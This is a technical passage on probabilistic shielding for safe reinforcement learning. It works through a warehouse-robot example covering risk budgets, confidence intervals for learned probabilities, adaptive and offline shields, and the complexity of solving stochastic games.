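In the loading-bay example, the limit is 0.5, and driving on in either bay ends in a crash. A robot that plans to drive on only in bay A assigns 1 to bay A and 0 to bay B before the coin toss. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts the assignment. If the coin sends the robot to bay A, the shield lets it drive on. A robot that plans to drive on in both bays must assign 1 to each. The average is then 1, so the shield rejects the assignment before the coin toss.

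So the two robots have made different proposals before either reaches a bay. The shield doesn't have to rely on these declarations, because it enforces each assigned budget when the run reaches the corresponding state.

An agent that declares nothing can't benefit from this. An engineer who wants to shield a finished robot controller has to add a fixed rule for dividing the budget. In the loading-bay example, any fixed rule that uses the whole budget gives one of the saturated shields, which still alters some safe policies.

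A learning agent can supply budgets, but it has to find good ones. For a given policy, the correct budget for each successor state is the risk of following that policy from there, which is unknown while the policy is still changing.

### Learning with a larger set of actions

The shield turns the original model into a larger one, where a state includes the budget and an action includes a probability distribution and an assignment. The learner then has infinitely many actions, even if the robot has only two. But the acceptable choices form a set with flat sides, so a learner can work with its corners, called *extreme points*.

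For a fixed assignment, the acceptable action probabilities satisfy one linear inequality, so each extreme point mixes at most two actions. When the robot is back at $s_0$ with a budget of 0.0111 and assigns 0.109 to $s_1$ and 0 to the goal, there are two extreme points. One is to always go around, and the other is to cross with probability 0.011 and otherwise go around.

The number of extreme points varies with the budget, while a neural network usually has a fixed number of outputs. The 2025 implementation therefore has the network output an ordered pair of actions, so a robot with four actions has 16 pairs to choose from. If the first action fits the budget, the robot takes it. If only the second fits, the robot mixes the two, giving the first as much probability as the budget allows. If neither fits, the software averages the acceptable extreme points, with more weight on those closer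 to the chosen actions.

If the model is finite and the action probabilities are fixed, the acceptable assignments also have finitely many extreme points, but the number can be large. Suppose an action in an MDP has ten equally likely successors, all with risk 0, and the budget is 0.5. Each extreme point assigns 1 to at most five successors and 0 to the rest, so this one decision has 638 extreme points.

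The 2026 implementation uses a heuristic to avoid this choice. The learner picks the action probabilities, and the program gives every successor its minimum $u(s')$ plus the same surplus, with the total capped at 1. The program makes the surplus as large as the inequality permits, which only requires sorting and solving a linear equation. If the learner's probabilities violate the inequality even without a surplus, the program switches to a precomputed safe choice.

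The heuristic loses nothing important at the crossing, where it also assigns 0.11 to $s_1$ after an advance and 0.0111 to $s_0$ after braking, because only one state besides the crash and the goal can follow each action. In the loading-bay example, it assigns 0.5 to each bay. A robot that needs to drive on in bay A can then do so only half the time, although a different assignment would let it drive on every time. The implemented shield is still sound, but the near-optimality theorem covers the full choice of assignments, not this heuristic.

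Training also takes longer. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested the shield with the learning algorithm PPO in environments of 81 to more than 100,000 states, using limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded agent met the limit during and after training. It usually converged slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, but much more slowly in two grid worlds with lava. There, the unshielded agent soon learned to head straight for its goal, while the shielded agent had to find a bridge or a way around the lava.

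The safe route is also harder to find, so the larger set of actions probably explains only part of that delay. The tests didn't include a threshold shield, which would have helped separate the two causes. The shielded agent did clearly better than agents trained with two common methods that build the safety constraint into the learning algorithm instead of blocking actions. Those agents seemed to learn the constraint but often earned little reward.

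*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapted the risk budget to learning without a model. The agent limits an expected cost, such as time spent in hazardous areas, and a neural network called a critic estimates the lowest achievable cost of each action. The agent sets one budget per action. A fixed rule then gives each successor state a budget equal to its estimated minimum cost plus the same surplus, much like the 2026 heuristic. The optimality proof covers only deterministic environments, where each action has one possible successor and the budget doesn't need to be divided. For random environments, the paper suggests learning which successors should get more of the budget.

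The guarantee also becomes weaker. If the critic's estimates are off by at most $\Delta$ and the cost discount factor is $\gamma_c$, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to $2\Delta/(1-\gamma_c)$. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of up to 2. In six simulated robot tasks with cost limits of 5 or 10, the agent mostly stayed within the limit during training, with occasional small violations. Calculating the maximum excess for a new task requires knowing the critic's error, and measuring that error requires knowing the true lowest costs.

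## Building a shield when the probabilities are unknown

Every shield so far has used the true probability, 0.1, that braking ends in a crash. In practice, an engineer has to estimate this probability, for example by counting crashes in a log of past braking attempts. The simplest approach is to put the observed frequency into the model and compute the shield as before, but the guarantee then holds only for the estimated model.

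### What goes wrong with a single estimate

Suppose the limit on total risk is 0.06 and the log contains 100 brakings. About 6% of such logs contain five crashes or fewer. With five crashes, the engineer estimates the crash probability of braking as 0.05, and the computed risk of crossing is $0.05+0.95\times 0.01=0.0595$. A shield with a risk budget then lets the robot cross, although the true risk is 0.109. A log of only 20 brakings has a 12% chance of containing no crashes, which would give an estimate of 0.

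These errors don't cancel out in a larger model. If the warehouse has 1,000 such crossings, each with its own log of 100 brakings, about 58 of them will look safe enough to cross. The shield allows crossing only at those, and a robot that saves time by crossing will learn to use them.

### An interval for each probability

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimate with a Clopper-Pearson interval. If $k$ of $n$ brakings ended in a crash, the interval's lower and upper ends are

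$$\check q=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,k,\,n-k+1\right),\qquad \hat q=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,k+1,\,n-k\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(x;a,b)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $x$. The lower end is 0 if $k=0$, and the upper end is 1 if $k=n$. The interval contains the true probability with probability at least $1-\tau$, where $\tau$ is the error allowance. With 10 crashes in 100 brakings and $\tau=0.05$, the upper end is about 0.176. If the true crash probability were that high, 10 or fewer crashes would occur 2.5% of the time.

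The adversary may then choose any value in the interval. This turns the learned model into a robust MDP, which the budget shield can handle. For braking, the worst choice is the upper end, 0.176. If going around still has its known risk of 0.01, the risk of braking is $0.176+0.824\times 0.01\approx 0.184$.

| Crashes in the log | 95% interval | Worst-case risk of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 0.184 |
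| 1,000 in 10,000 | 0.094 to 0.106 | 0.115 |
| (true probability known) | 0.1 | 0.109 |

A hundred times as much data makes the interval about a tenth as wide. But with a limit of 0.11, the robot still can't cross with certainty after 10,000 logged brakings, because the worst-case risk is 0.115. The upper end of the interval would have to fall to about 0.101, which takes roughly 340,000 brakings. Allowing the robot to cross with certainty therefore takes the most data when the true risk is just below the limit.

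If an action has more than two outcomes, the adversary can't set each one to its worst value, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Instead, the adversary starts with every outcome at the lower end of its range and gives the remaining probability to the riskiest outcomes first. Suppose an action leads to a crash with probability 0.05 to 0.18, to $s_1$ with 0.1 to 0.3 and to the goal with 0.6 to 0.8. The lower ends add up to 0.75. Of the remaining 0.25, the adversary adds 0.13 to the crash and 0.12 to $s_1$. With a risk of 0.109 at $s_1$, the action's risk is $0.18+0.22\times 0.109\approx 0.204$.

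### Dividing the error allowance

A 95% interval for braking has a 5% chance of missing the true probability. The shield's guarantee requires every interval to contain its true value. If the model has $\psi$ transitions and each interval has a chance $\tau$ of missing, the chance that at least one misses is at most $\psi\tau$. The engineer therefore sets $\tau$ to the total allowed chance of error divided by $\psi$.

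The crossing has eight uncertain transitions, from four actions with two random outcomes each. For an overall confidence of 0.95, each interval is allowed an error probability of $0.05/8=0.00625$. The upper end of the interval for 10 crashes in 100 brakings then rises from 0.176 to about 0.209, and the worst-case risk of braking rises from 0.184 to 0.217.

The number of samples needed per action grows slowly with the size of the model. With a million transitions, the intervals are about 2.8 times as wide as with one, so each action needs roughly eight times as many samples to keep them the same width. Large models need many samples mainly because every action in every state must be sampled separately.

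The finished guarantee combines a limit on the probability of a crash with a confidence that the limit holds. With a limit of 0.11 and a confidence of 0.95, there is a chance of up to 5% that the data were unrepresentative, in which case the limit may not hold for any run. The robot therefore crashes with probability at most 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16. A confidence of 0.95 would make little sense for a limit of 0.001, because the chance of unrepresentative data could be fifty times the limit.

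### Outcomes that never occurred

No number of samples can show that an outcome is impossible. If the robot stays at the goal 10,000 times without crashing, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a crash there still extends to about 0.0004. In the model, the robot stays at the goal forever, so an adversary that picks 0.0004 at every step eventually causes a crash, which gives every action a worst-case risk of 1.

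The engineer can avoid this by supplying the transition graph, which lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) show that it is enough to know how many outcomes each action has. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees that hold with a chosen confidence.)

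Alternatively, the engineer can supply a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every possible outcome. If the lower ends for the observed outcomes add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is too small for another outcome. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, 10,000 brakings aren't quite enough, because the lower ends for crashing and for returning to $s_0$ add up to about 0.988. The test succeeds after about 14,000.

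Both kinds of knowledge are assumptions that the data can't confirm. If a forklift battery catches fire once in a million hours, the engineer may leave the fire out of the graph or set $p_{\min}$ too high, and in either case the guarantee won't cover it.

### How well learned shields work

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie in the learned intervals, their shield keeps the total risk in the real MDP within the limit. In June 2026, they tested it on two versions each of three environments:

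| Environment | States | Failure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 1,040 | using the fast download more than 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, alternative | 2,222 | a randomly changing danger level exceeds 20 | 0.5 |
| Gridworld | 225 | stepping on a bomb | 0.5 |
| Gridworld with medics | 4,950 | not getting treatment in time after a bomb | 0.01 |
| Pacman | 4,624 | meeting the ghost | 0.05 |
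| Slippery Pacman | 4,624 | meeting the ghost | 0.5 |

For the alternative media-streaming test and the Pacman tests, the table gives the number of states in the shield's simplified model. A simulator provided between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state, and the overall confidence was 0.95. The experiments compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one used point estimates, and two used intervals, one with a known graph and one with only $p_{\min}$.

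The point-estimate shield often earned high rewards but frequently exceeded the risk limit with small and moderate samples. Both interval shields stayed within the limit. With few samples they were overcautious, and in some cases, such as slippery Pacman, no interval shield existed because the worst-case risk at the start exceeded the limit. As the samples increased, their rewards approached those of the shield built from the true probabilities.

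The measured safety rates are weaker evidence than the proof. Each evaluation covered 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds. An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 21% chance of completing 15 episodes without a failure, so one evaluation can't distinguish it from an agent that meets Pacman's limit of 0.05. In the first media-streaming test, failure depends only on how often the agent uses the fast download, so sampling error in the random buffer barely affects safety.

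The near-optimality theorem has the opposite problem, because the shields did much better than it guarantees. With rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$, it bounds the loss in expected reward, as a share of the largest possible loss, by

$$\varepsilon_\beta+\gamma^T+\frac{T\eta+\Delta}{\kappa+T\eta+\Delta}$$

for the best choice of a number of steps $T$. The term $\varepsilon_\beta$ comes from using upper bounds on the risks instead of exact values. The number $\eta$ is the largest distance between a true distribution and one in the learned set, $\Delta$ is the largest resulting error in a state's risk, and $\kappa$ is how far below the limit a cautious policy can keep the worst-case risk. The proof has the agent imitate the original policy for $T$ steps, then play safely, with an occasional fully cautious run to make up for the model error.

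In Pacman, $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.05. With $\gamma=0.99$, keeping this bound below 0.2 requires $\eta$ to be about 0.00003, even if the other errors are zero. Reaching that $\eta$ for an outcome with probability 0.1 takes hundreds of millions of samples. The theorem shows that the loss disappears as the data grow, but it doesn't explain the good rewards with 20,000 samples.

Even 20,000 samples per action is a lot to collect outside a simulator. Sampling just one action in each of Pacman's 4,624 states would take about 92 million samples. At the crossing, 10,000 real braking attempts would include about 1,000 crashes. If an engineer uses a simulator instead, the guarantee applies only to the simulator's probabilities, and the engineer still has to show that the real floor behaves the same way.

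### Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the only data are records of an existing policy, and the engineer can't collect more. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds a shield for this case. It assumes a known graph and uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an interval of

$$\frac{k}{n}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2n}}$$

around the observed frequency. This is simpler than Clopper-Pearson but wider when the outcome is rare. For 10 crashes in 100 brakings and $\tau=0.05$, the upper end is 0.236 instead of 0.176. The implementation smooths the observed frequencies slightly before adding the margin.

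A model checker then computes the worst-case probability that each action leads to a failure, which here includes never reaching the target. The shield blocks an action if this probability exceeds a threshold. The learning algorithm improves on the recorded policy where it has enough data and otherwise keeps that policy's action probabilities. If the recorded policy used a blocked action, the algorithm divides that action's probability equally among the allowed ones.

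If each state has at least one action that meets the threshold in the learned model, then with a confidence of 0.9, every action the shield allows meets the threshold in the true MDP. Like other threshold shields, this one does not limit the total risk of a run, no matter how good the data is.

The experiments covered three small environments with 26 to 64 states and a Pacman maze with about 118,000. Each experiment ran 1,000 times with new data. Shielding helped most with small datasets, and it improved the worst 1% of runs more than the average. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

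On a frozen lake with holes, the shielded agents needed little data to avoid the holes, but they didn't reach the goal. The safety requirement included reaching the goal, but a threshold shield can let an agent delay forever as long as each action leaves a safe route open. In some tests, more data made the shielded version of the recorded policy worse, because the intervals shrank and more of the policy's risky actions passed the fixed threshold.

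### Learning during training

Brorholt and colleagues start without data and learn the probabilities while the agent trains. Their algorithm is given the graph, counts the outcomes of the agent's actions, and recomputes a threshold shield every 1,000 episodes. At first almost every action looks unsafe, so the shield allows only actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. To avoid this, the agent ignores the shield 5% of the time and takes a random action. When these random choices were limited to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

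The study compared three ways to estimate the probabilities: a single estimate, Hoeffding intervals, and the default method, which updates a starting interval by averaging it with the data. Only Hoeffding intervals give a guarantee from a finite amount of data. The default method becomes overconfident. Suppose it starts with an interval from 0.01 to 0.99 for the probability that braking ends in a crash, and gives that interval the weight of ten observations. After 1,000 crashes in 10,000 brakings, the interval runs from 0.0999 to 0.1009, about a twelfth of the width of the Clopper-Pearson interval. If the true probability is 0.1, an interval calculated this way contains it only about 12% of the time.

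Even the Hoeffding version doesn't guarantee safe training, because of the unshielded choices. Its formula also divides the error allowance among the transitions but not among the successive shields, so its confidence of 0.9 applies to each shield separately. The chance that at least one shield relies on a wrong interval can therefore exceed 0.1.

The experiments covered a plane avoiding another aircraft, an ant avoiding a predator, a field of sinkholes, a choice between two roads, and a spacecraft-like task near a gravity well. In most of these, the adaptive shield led to about as many failures during training as a shield with the true probabilities. The table shows how the final policies changed with the number of episodes between updates. Each cell gives the mean reward and the probability of failure per episode, averaged over 100 repetitions.

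| Environment | Every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 episodes | Every 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Ant | −10.74 / 9.7% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Two roads | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% |
| Gravity | −2.32 / 0% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

No update interval was best in every case. The shield's threshold was 0.05, but the final aircraft policies failed more often than that in all three columns. The aircraft finds a mediocre route early and collects most of its data there. That route then looks safer than unexplored routes, whose probability intervals are still wide, so the shield keeps the aircraft on it. More caution about uncertain probabilities can therefore lead to a less safe policy.

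### Learning a game

In a stochastic game, the opponent also affects which data the agent can collect. If the other vehicle yields in every test, the robot never reaches $s_1$ and learns nothing about braking. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) uses a similar example to show that learning with guarantees is impossible if the opponent is hostile while the agent learns.

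The available methods therefore need the opponent's cooperation during learning. In 2019, Ashok and colleagues presented the first algorithm with PAC guarantees for reaching a set of states without a time limit in a stochastic game. It works like the simulation-guided form of bounded value iteration, but estimates the probabilities by counting outcomes. It requires either control over the opponent's actions in the simulation or an opponent that plays fairly. The algorithm often gave reasonably precise results within minutes, while an earlier method for MDPs could take longer than the age of the universe to make its first update. But the 2019 algorithm is also designed to be precise only at the starting state, which isn't enough for a shield.

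The 2019 algorithm came without a bound on the number of samples. Asadi and colleagues give one that is polynomial in the size of the game and in $L$, an upper limit on the average time to reach the target in runs that reach it. Their two players learn separately, without sharing observations, but both follow the learning procedure. The bound is far too large for planning an experiment, since it grows with $L^7$ and with the tenth power of one over the permitted error. For five states, two actions, $L=10$ and an error of 0.01, its main term exceeds $10^{29}$.

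For games with simultaneous moves, *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) gives an algorithm in which one learner controls both players and is given the transition graph. The algorithm searches for a Nash equilibrium (a stable pair of strategies) in games where the players' interests need not be opposed. Its bound on the number of samples grows only with the inverse square of the permitted error, but it also grows as the hardest state and action to reach become less likely to occur. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to calculate worst-case results when the engineer already has intervals for the probabilities in such a game.

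None of these algorithms produces a shield, but an engineer can combine their main assumption with the budget shield. In tests or a simulator, the engineer controls the other vehicle and makes it advance often enough to measure the outcomes of braking. The engineer then builds the shield as if the adversary chose both the vehicle's move and the crash probabilities within their intervals. If the true probabilities lie in the intervals, this adversary can reproduce anything that can happen in the real game, so the limit on total risk still holds.

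### Opponents that adapt and floors that change

More data reduces sampling error, but it can't make an adaptive opponent predictable. If vehicles advanced in 200 of 10,000 logged encounters, the 95% interval for the frequency runs from about 0.017 to 0.023. This interval no longer applies once drivers change their behavior in response to the robot, and another million encounters from the same period would only have narrowed it. The model therefore has to treat advancing as the adversary's choice.

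The probabilities can also drift as the floor wears down or the tires age, even though nobody reacts to the robot. Old data then become misleading. Suppose the first 10,000 brakings contain 1,000 crashes, and the crash probability then rises from 0.1 to 0.15. If the next 1,000 brakings contain 150 crashes, the combined log has 1,150 crashes in 11,000 brakings. Its 95% interval is about 0.099 to 0.110, well below the new probability.

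One remedy is to give old observations less weight. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) multiplies all earlier counts for an action by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 whenever a new observation is added. The total weight approaches $1/(1-\lambda)$, so $\lambda=0.9$ leaves the equivalent of ten observations. With so few observations, the estimate follows changes quickly but never becomes precise. Keeping the equivalent of 10,000 observations would require $\lambda=0.9999$, and the estimate would then take thousands of brakings to catch up with a change.

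The experiments tested shields that corrected traffic lights in a simulator, using $\lambda=0.3$, the equivalent of about 1.4 observations. When traffic shifted to one direction at a junction, or a blocked highway in Helsinki sent cars through side streets, the shields reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with the unshielded controller. The shields weighed the number of waiting cars against a penalty for intervening, so an occasional bad estimate meant a longer queue. The method gives no confidence guarantee, which a shield meant to limit crashes would need.

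Another remedy is to watch for a change and then start collecting data again. The same paper suggests CUSUM, a standard test that adds up deviations from the expected average and raises an alarm when the sum becomes too large. Until the alarm, the robot relies on the old intervals, and afterwards the engineer has few samples, so the new intervals are wide. If the engineer knows the range within which the floor can change, a safer option is to let the adversary choose from that whole range from the start, although this makes the shield more restrictive when conditions are good.

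## How hard the computation is and how large a model can be

Even with good data and a correct game, an engineer may be unable to compute a shield because the game takes too long to solve or doesn't fit into memory. The solving time depends on the kind of game and its number of states, which depends on how much of the warehouse the model describes. In autumn 2026, mathematicians settled how hard turn-based games of a given size are to solve, but the number of states is the bigger obstacle for shields.

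### MDPs and linear programming

If the vehicle at the crossing always advances, the game becomes an MDP. The robot's risks $x_0$ at $s_0$ and $x_1$ at $s_1$ then solve a linear program:

$$\text{maximise } x_0+x_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0\le 0.01,\quad x_0\le x_1,\quad x_1\le 0.1+0.9\,x_0,\quad x_1\le 0.3 .$$

Each constraint keeps a state's number at or below the risk of one action. The largest numbers that satisfy all of them are 0.01 and 0.109, the true risks. (If the robot can also wait at $s_0$, a graph search must first set the risk there to 0.)

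The time needed to solve a linear program grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, for example with its square or cube. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this has been known since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but that the method takes more calculation steps when the input has more digits. A preprint that OpenAI released on November 24, 2026 gives an algorithm without this dependence. The number of steps needed to solve an MDP therefore no longer has to grow when the engineer writes a slip probability with more digits.

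### Why games looked harder

The linear program stops working once the vehicle has a choice. At $v$, where the vehicle decides, the risk is the larger of 0.02 and $x_1$, so $x_v$ must be the smallest value that is at least as large as both. But a program that maximises all the unknowns raises $x_v$ to 1 here. The robot's risks must be as large as their constraints permit and the vehicle's as small as theirs permit, and a single linear objective can't express both.

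In *The Complexity of Stochastic Games* (1992), Anne Condon showed that the question "is the risk at $s_0$ at most $p$?" nevertheless has a short proof whether the answer is yes or no. If the answer is yes, the proof is a policy for the agent. Once the policy is fixed, only the adversary has choices, so a linear program can check the risk. At the crossing, "go around at $s_0$, brake at $s_1$" proves that the risk is at most 0.05. If the answer is no, the proof is a strategy for the adversary. "Always advance" proves that the risk exceeds 0.005, because the robot's best response to it has risk 0.01.

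Problems with short proofs for "yes" answers belong to the class NP, and those with short proofs for "no" answers belong to coNP. If a problem in both classes were NP-hard, the two classes would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. Computing worst-case risks is a problem in both classes, so there was good reason to think it is easier than finding the most permissive safe set of actions, which is NP-hard. But short proofs can exist without being easy to find, and for more than thirty years nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for computing these risks.

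Progress was slow. In 1995, Walter Ludwig published a randomised algorithm whose running time is *subexponential*, meaning it grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of states. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) improved bounds of this kind in July 2026. The first subexponential algorithm that doesn't use randomness also dates from 2026. In *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) credit it to Feodorov and Haslebacher, who built on an earlier version of the theorem in that paper.

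### The results of autumn 2026

In October, Soleymani and Farina (2026) proved a much better bound in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. They treat one round of value iteration as a function $f$ that turns a list of $d$ numbers, one per state, into a new list. If two lists differ by at most 0.05 in every state, the new lists do too, because minima, maxima and averages can't enlarge the largest difference.

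Now suppose that before every move the run ends harmlessly with a tiny probability $\gamma$. Then $f$ shrinks the largest difference by a factor of at least $1-\gamma$, which makes it a *contraction*, and the equations have exactly one solution. This also removes the false solutions that appear when the robot can wait at $s_0$. The equation there becomes

$$r(s_0)=(1-\gamma)\min\{\,r(s_0),\;0.01,\;r(v)\,\},$$

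and only 0 satisfies it. If $\gamma$ is small enough, the solution is so close to the original risks that a program can recover them exactly, since each is a fraction with a limited number of digits.

Value iteration may need about $\frac1\gamma\log\frac1\varepsilon$ rounds to reach precision $\varepsilon$, which is too many to run when $\gamma$ is exponentially small. Soleymani and Farina's program instead keeps a lower and an upper limit on each state's value, with the same gap between them in every state. Each round moves one of the two limits inward by an eighth of the gap, so after 52 rounds the gap is below 0.001, however small $\gamma$ is.

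The hard part is to decide which limit the program can safely move. It divides the states into two halves, solves a smaller problem for each half and combines the results. This gives a reliable answer only for states whose true value lies extremely close to one of the limits, so the program repeats the procedure with different limits and takes a majority vote. The total number of steps is at most

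$$\Bigl(\log\frac{1}{\gamma\varepsilon}\Bigr)^{C\log^2 d}$$

for some constant $C$. For turn-based stochastic games, this is *quasipolynomial*, which means that the exponent grows with the size of the game, but only like a power of its logarithm. By Soleymani and Farina's comparison, the logarithm of the running time fell from the order of $\sqrt d\,\log^2 d$ to the order of $\log^3 d$. For a million states, and ignoring constants, that is a drop from about 191,000 to about 2,600. A running time of $e^{2600}$ is of course still useless.

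OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games at about the same time. In a mean-payoff game, the players compete over a long-run average reward. The algorithms appear in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model. The one for stochastic games uses at most $2^{O(\log^2 L)}$ operations for an input of $L$ bits. This also covers worst-case risks, because a polynomial-time method for either kind of game yields one for the other.

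*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) proves that its algorithm finds exact values and best strategies for both sides in $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, where $N$ measures the size of the game and $k$ is the number of positions at which chance decides. For a fixed $k$, this is polynomial in $N$, and the number of operations doesn't depend on the probabilities or rewards.

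Their algorithm removes the random positions one at a time. At the crossing, it could replace the outcome of braking with an ending whose risk $x$ is unknown. In the remaining game, going around is still the best action at $s_0$, with risk 0.01, whatever $x$ is. Braking from $s_1$ then has risk $0.1+0.9\times 0.01=0.109$, and $x$ must equal this risk. In general, the computed risk changes with $x$, but the computed risk minus $x$ always falls as $x$ rises, so there is only one solution. Each removal roughly squares the amount of computation, which is why the exponent doubles with every random position. The crossing has four random positions. A wet floor with 104 tiles, on which the robot may slip in each of four directions, has 416, so the bound has $2^{416}$ in the exponent and is too large to be useful.

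Later, on November 28, Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, listed a polynomial-time algorithm without this restriction. It finds the best strategy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which include the turn-based games used for shields. The result also follows from combining two of the papers above. Soleymani and Farina had pointed out that a polynomial-time method for finding the fixed points of contractions would solve these games in polynomial time. A lemma in Lu and colleagues' paper, based on the construction in OpenAI's linear-programming preprint, provides such a method. Lu and colleagues use the lemma only for their own theorem, which gives a polynomial running time only when the number of random positions is fixed.

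### Why solvers have not changed

The new polynomial bound is too large for practical use. For $d$ unknowns, the lemma's algorithm works through a tree of about $d^{60}$ trial points, called probes. The crossing has only three unknown risks, but with the constants in the proof, finding them would take more than $10^{51}$ probes. Value iteration finds them in four rounds. The constants make the proof simple, and someone may well find much better ones. Lu and colleagues report no experiments, and PRISM-games and Tempest still rely on value iteration and related methods.

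These methods can be very slow on games designed to make them slow, but such games seldom resemble real problems like running a warehouse. Researchers use *smoothed analysis* to try to explain such gaps between theory and practice, by measuring the running time after small random changes to the input. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives polynomial bounds of this kind, but only for games without chance events. Huiberts describes a similar gap for the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture means that the textbook version of this method can't run in polynomial time. But the smallest counterexample has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, and real implementations use tricks that the textbook version lacks.

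The results of 2026 therefore matter little to an engineer choosing a solver, but they show that no fundamental obstacle prevents a method from being both fast and reliable on every turn-based game.

### Simultaneous moves

If the robot and the vehicles choose at the same time, the best policy may be random, as in matching pennies. The risk can also be an irrational number, even when every probability in the model is a simple fraction. For example, suppose a robot and a forklift enter a two-lane aisle and choose lanes simultaneously. They pass safely if they choose different lanes and crash if both choose the left lane. The right lane is wider, so if both choose it, they crash with probability 1/2 and otherwise back up and try again.

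Let $x$ be the lowest crash probability the robot can guarantee. If both choose the right lane, the risk is $(1+x)/2$. The robot should choose the left lane with the probability $q$ that makes the forklift's two options equally harmful:

$$q=(1-q)\,\frac{1+x}{2}.$$

Since $q$ is also the crash probability if the forklift chooses left, $x=q$. The equation simplifies to $x^2+2x-1=0$, so $x=\sqrt2-1\approx 0.414$. This number is irrational, so a program has to store an approximation or the equation itself.

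One of the players may also have no best strategy. Suppose the robot can use a barrier once. In each round, the forklift either charges or holds back, and the robot either uses the barrier or saves it. A charge against the barrier permanently disables the forklift, and any other charge causes a crash. If the forklift charges with probability 0.01 in every round, the robot crashes with probability at least 0.99. Lower charging probabilities can bring this bound arbitrarily close to 1, but no strategy reaches 1. Whenever the forklift charges with positive probability, the robot might use the barrier in that round, and if the forklift never charges, there is no crash.

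Only the side trying to reach a set of states can lack a best strategy. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) recall in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* that the side trying to avoid the set always has one that depends only on the current state. This helps with shields, because the robot is on the avoiding side. But even nearly optimal strategies may need probabilities that are doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. For example, $2^{-2^{10}}$ is about $10^{-308}$, close to the limit of ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

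A short proof therefore can't just list the strategy's probabilities. An earlier method used a more compact notation, but checking a strategy written that way was a hard problem. Asadi and Chatterjee proved in November 2026 that approximate values have proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a risk is above or below a limit, given that it isn't too close to the limit, is now known to be in both NP and coNP, as has been known for turn-based games since 1992.

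Comparing a risk exactly with a limit looks much harder. Asadi and Chatterjee show that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a number is positive when the number is given only by a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Squaring 2 thirty times produces a number with about a billion binary digits, so a program can't always write the number out to check its sign. A shield rarely needs an exact comparison, because it can use an upper bound on the risk and block any action that the bound doesn't show to be within the limit.

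Soleymani and Farina's algorithm also approximates values in games with simultaneous moves if the run has some chance $\gamma$ of ending at each step. It doesn't give a quasipolynomial method for runs of unlimited length, because approximating their values may require a doubly exponentially small $\gamma$, which takes exponentially many digits to write.

### Hidden information

If a shelf hides the forklift from the robot's camera, the robot has to act on what it believes about the forklift's position. Suppose the forklift leaves its place with probability 0.3 per step, and the robot can't see it leave. After $n$ steps, the probability that it is still there is $0.7^n$, which is different for every $n$. A model whose states are the robot's beliefs can therefore be infinite, even if the warehouse has only a few tiles.

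For runs of unlimited length, hidden states make the problem unsolvable in general. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Related Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2003) that no algorithm can decide, for every model with hidden states, whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Their result holds even without an adversary, and it applies directly to requirements that count never reaching the goal as a failure.

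If the number of steps is fixed, a program can in principle check every history of actions and observations. With four actions, two possible observations and ten steps, there are $8^{10}$ histories, or about a billion.

It takes less computation to give the adversary extra power. The model records only what the robot can see, so the robot can carry out any policy in the model. The adversary may place a hidden forklift on any tile out of view. The real forklift can't do more than that, so the computed risks are upper bounds on the real risks. The disadvantage is that the robot must treat every blind corner as if a forklift were waiting behind it.

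### How fast the number of states grows

A polynomial-time algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of states, not in the length of the file that describes them. Adding another forklift to a PRISM-games file takes a few more lines, but on a floor with 104 free tiles it multiplies the number of joint positions by 104.

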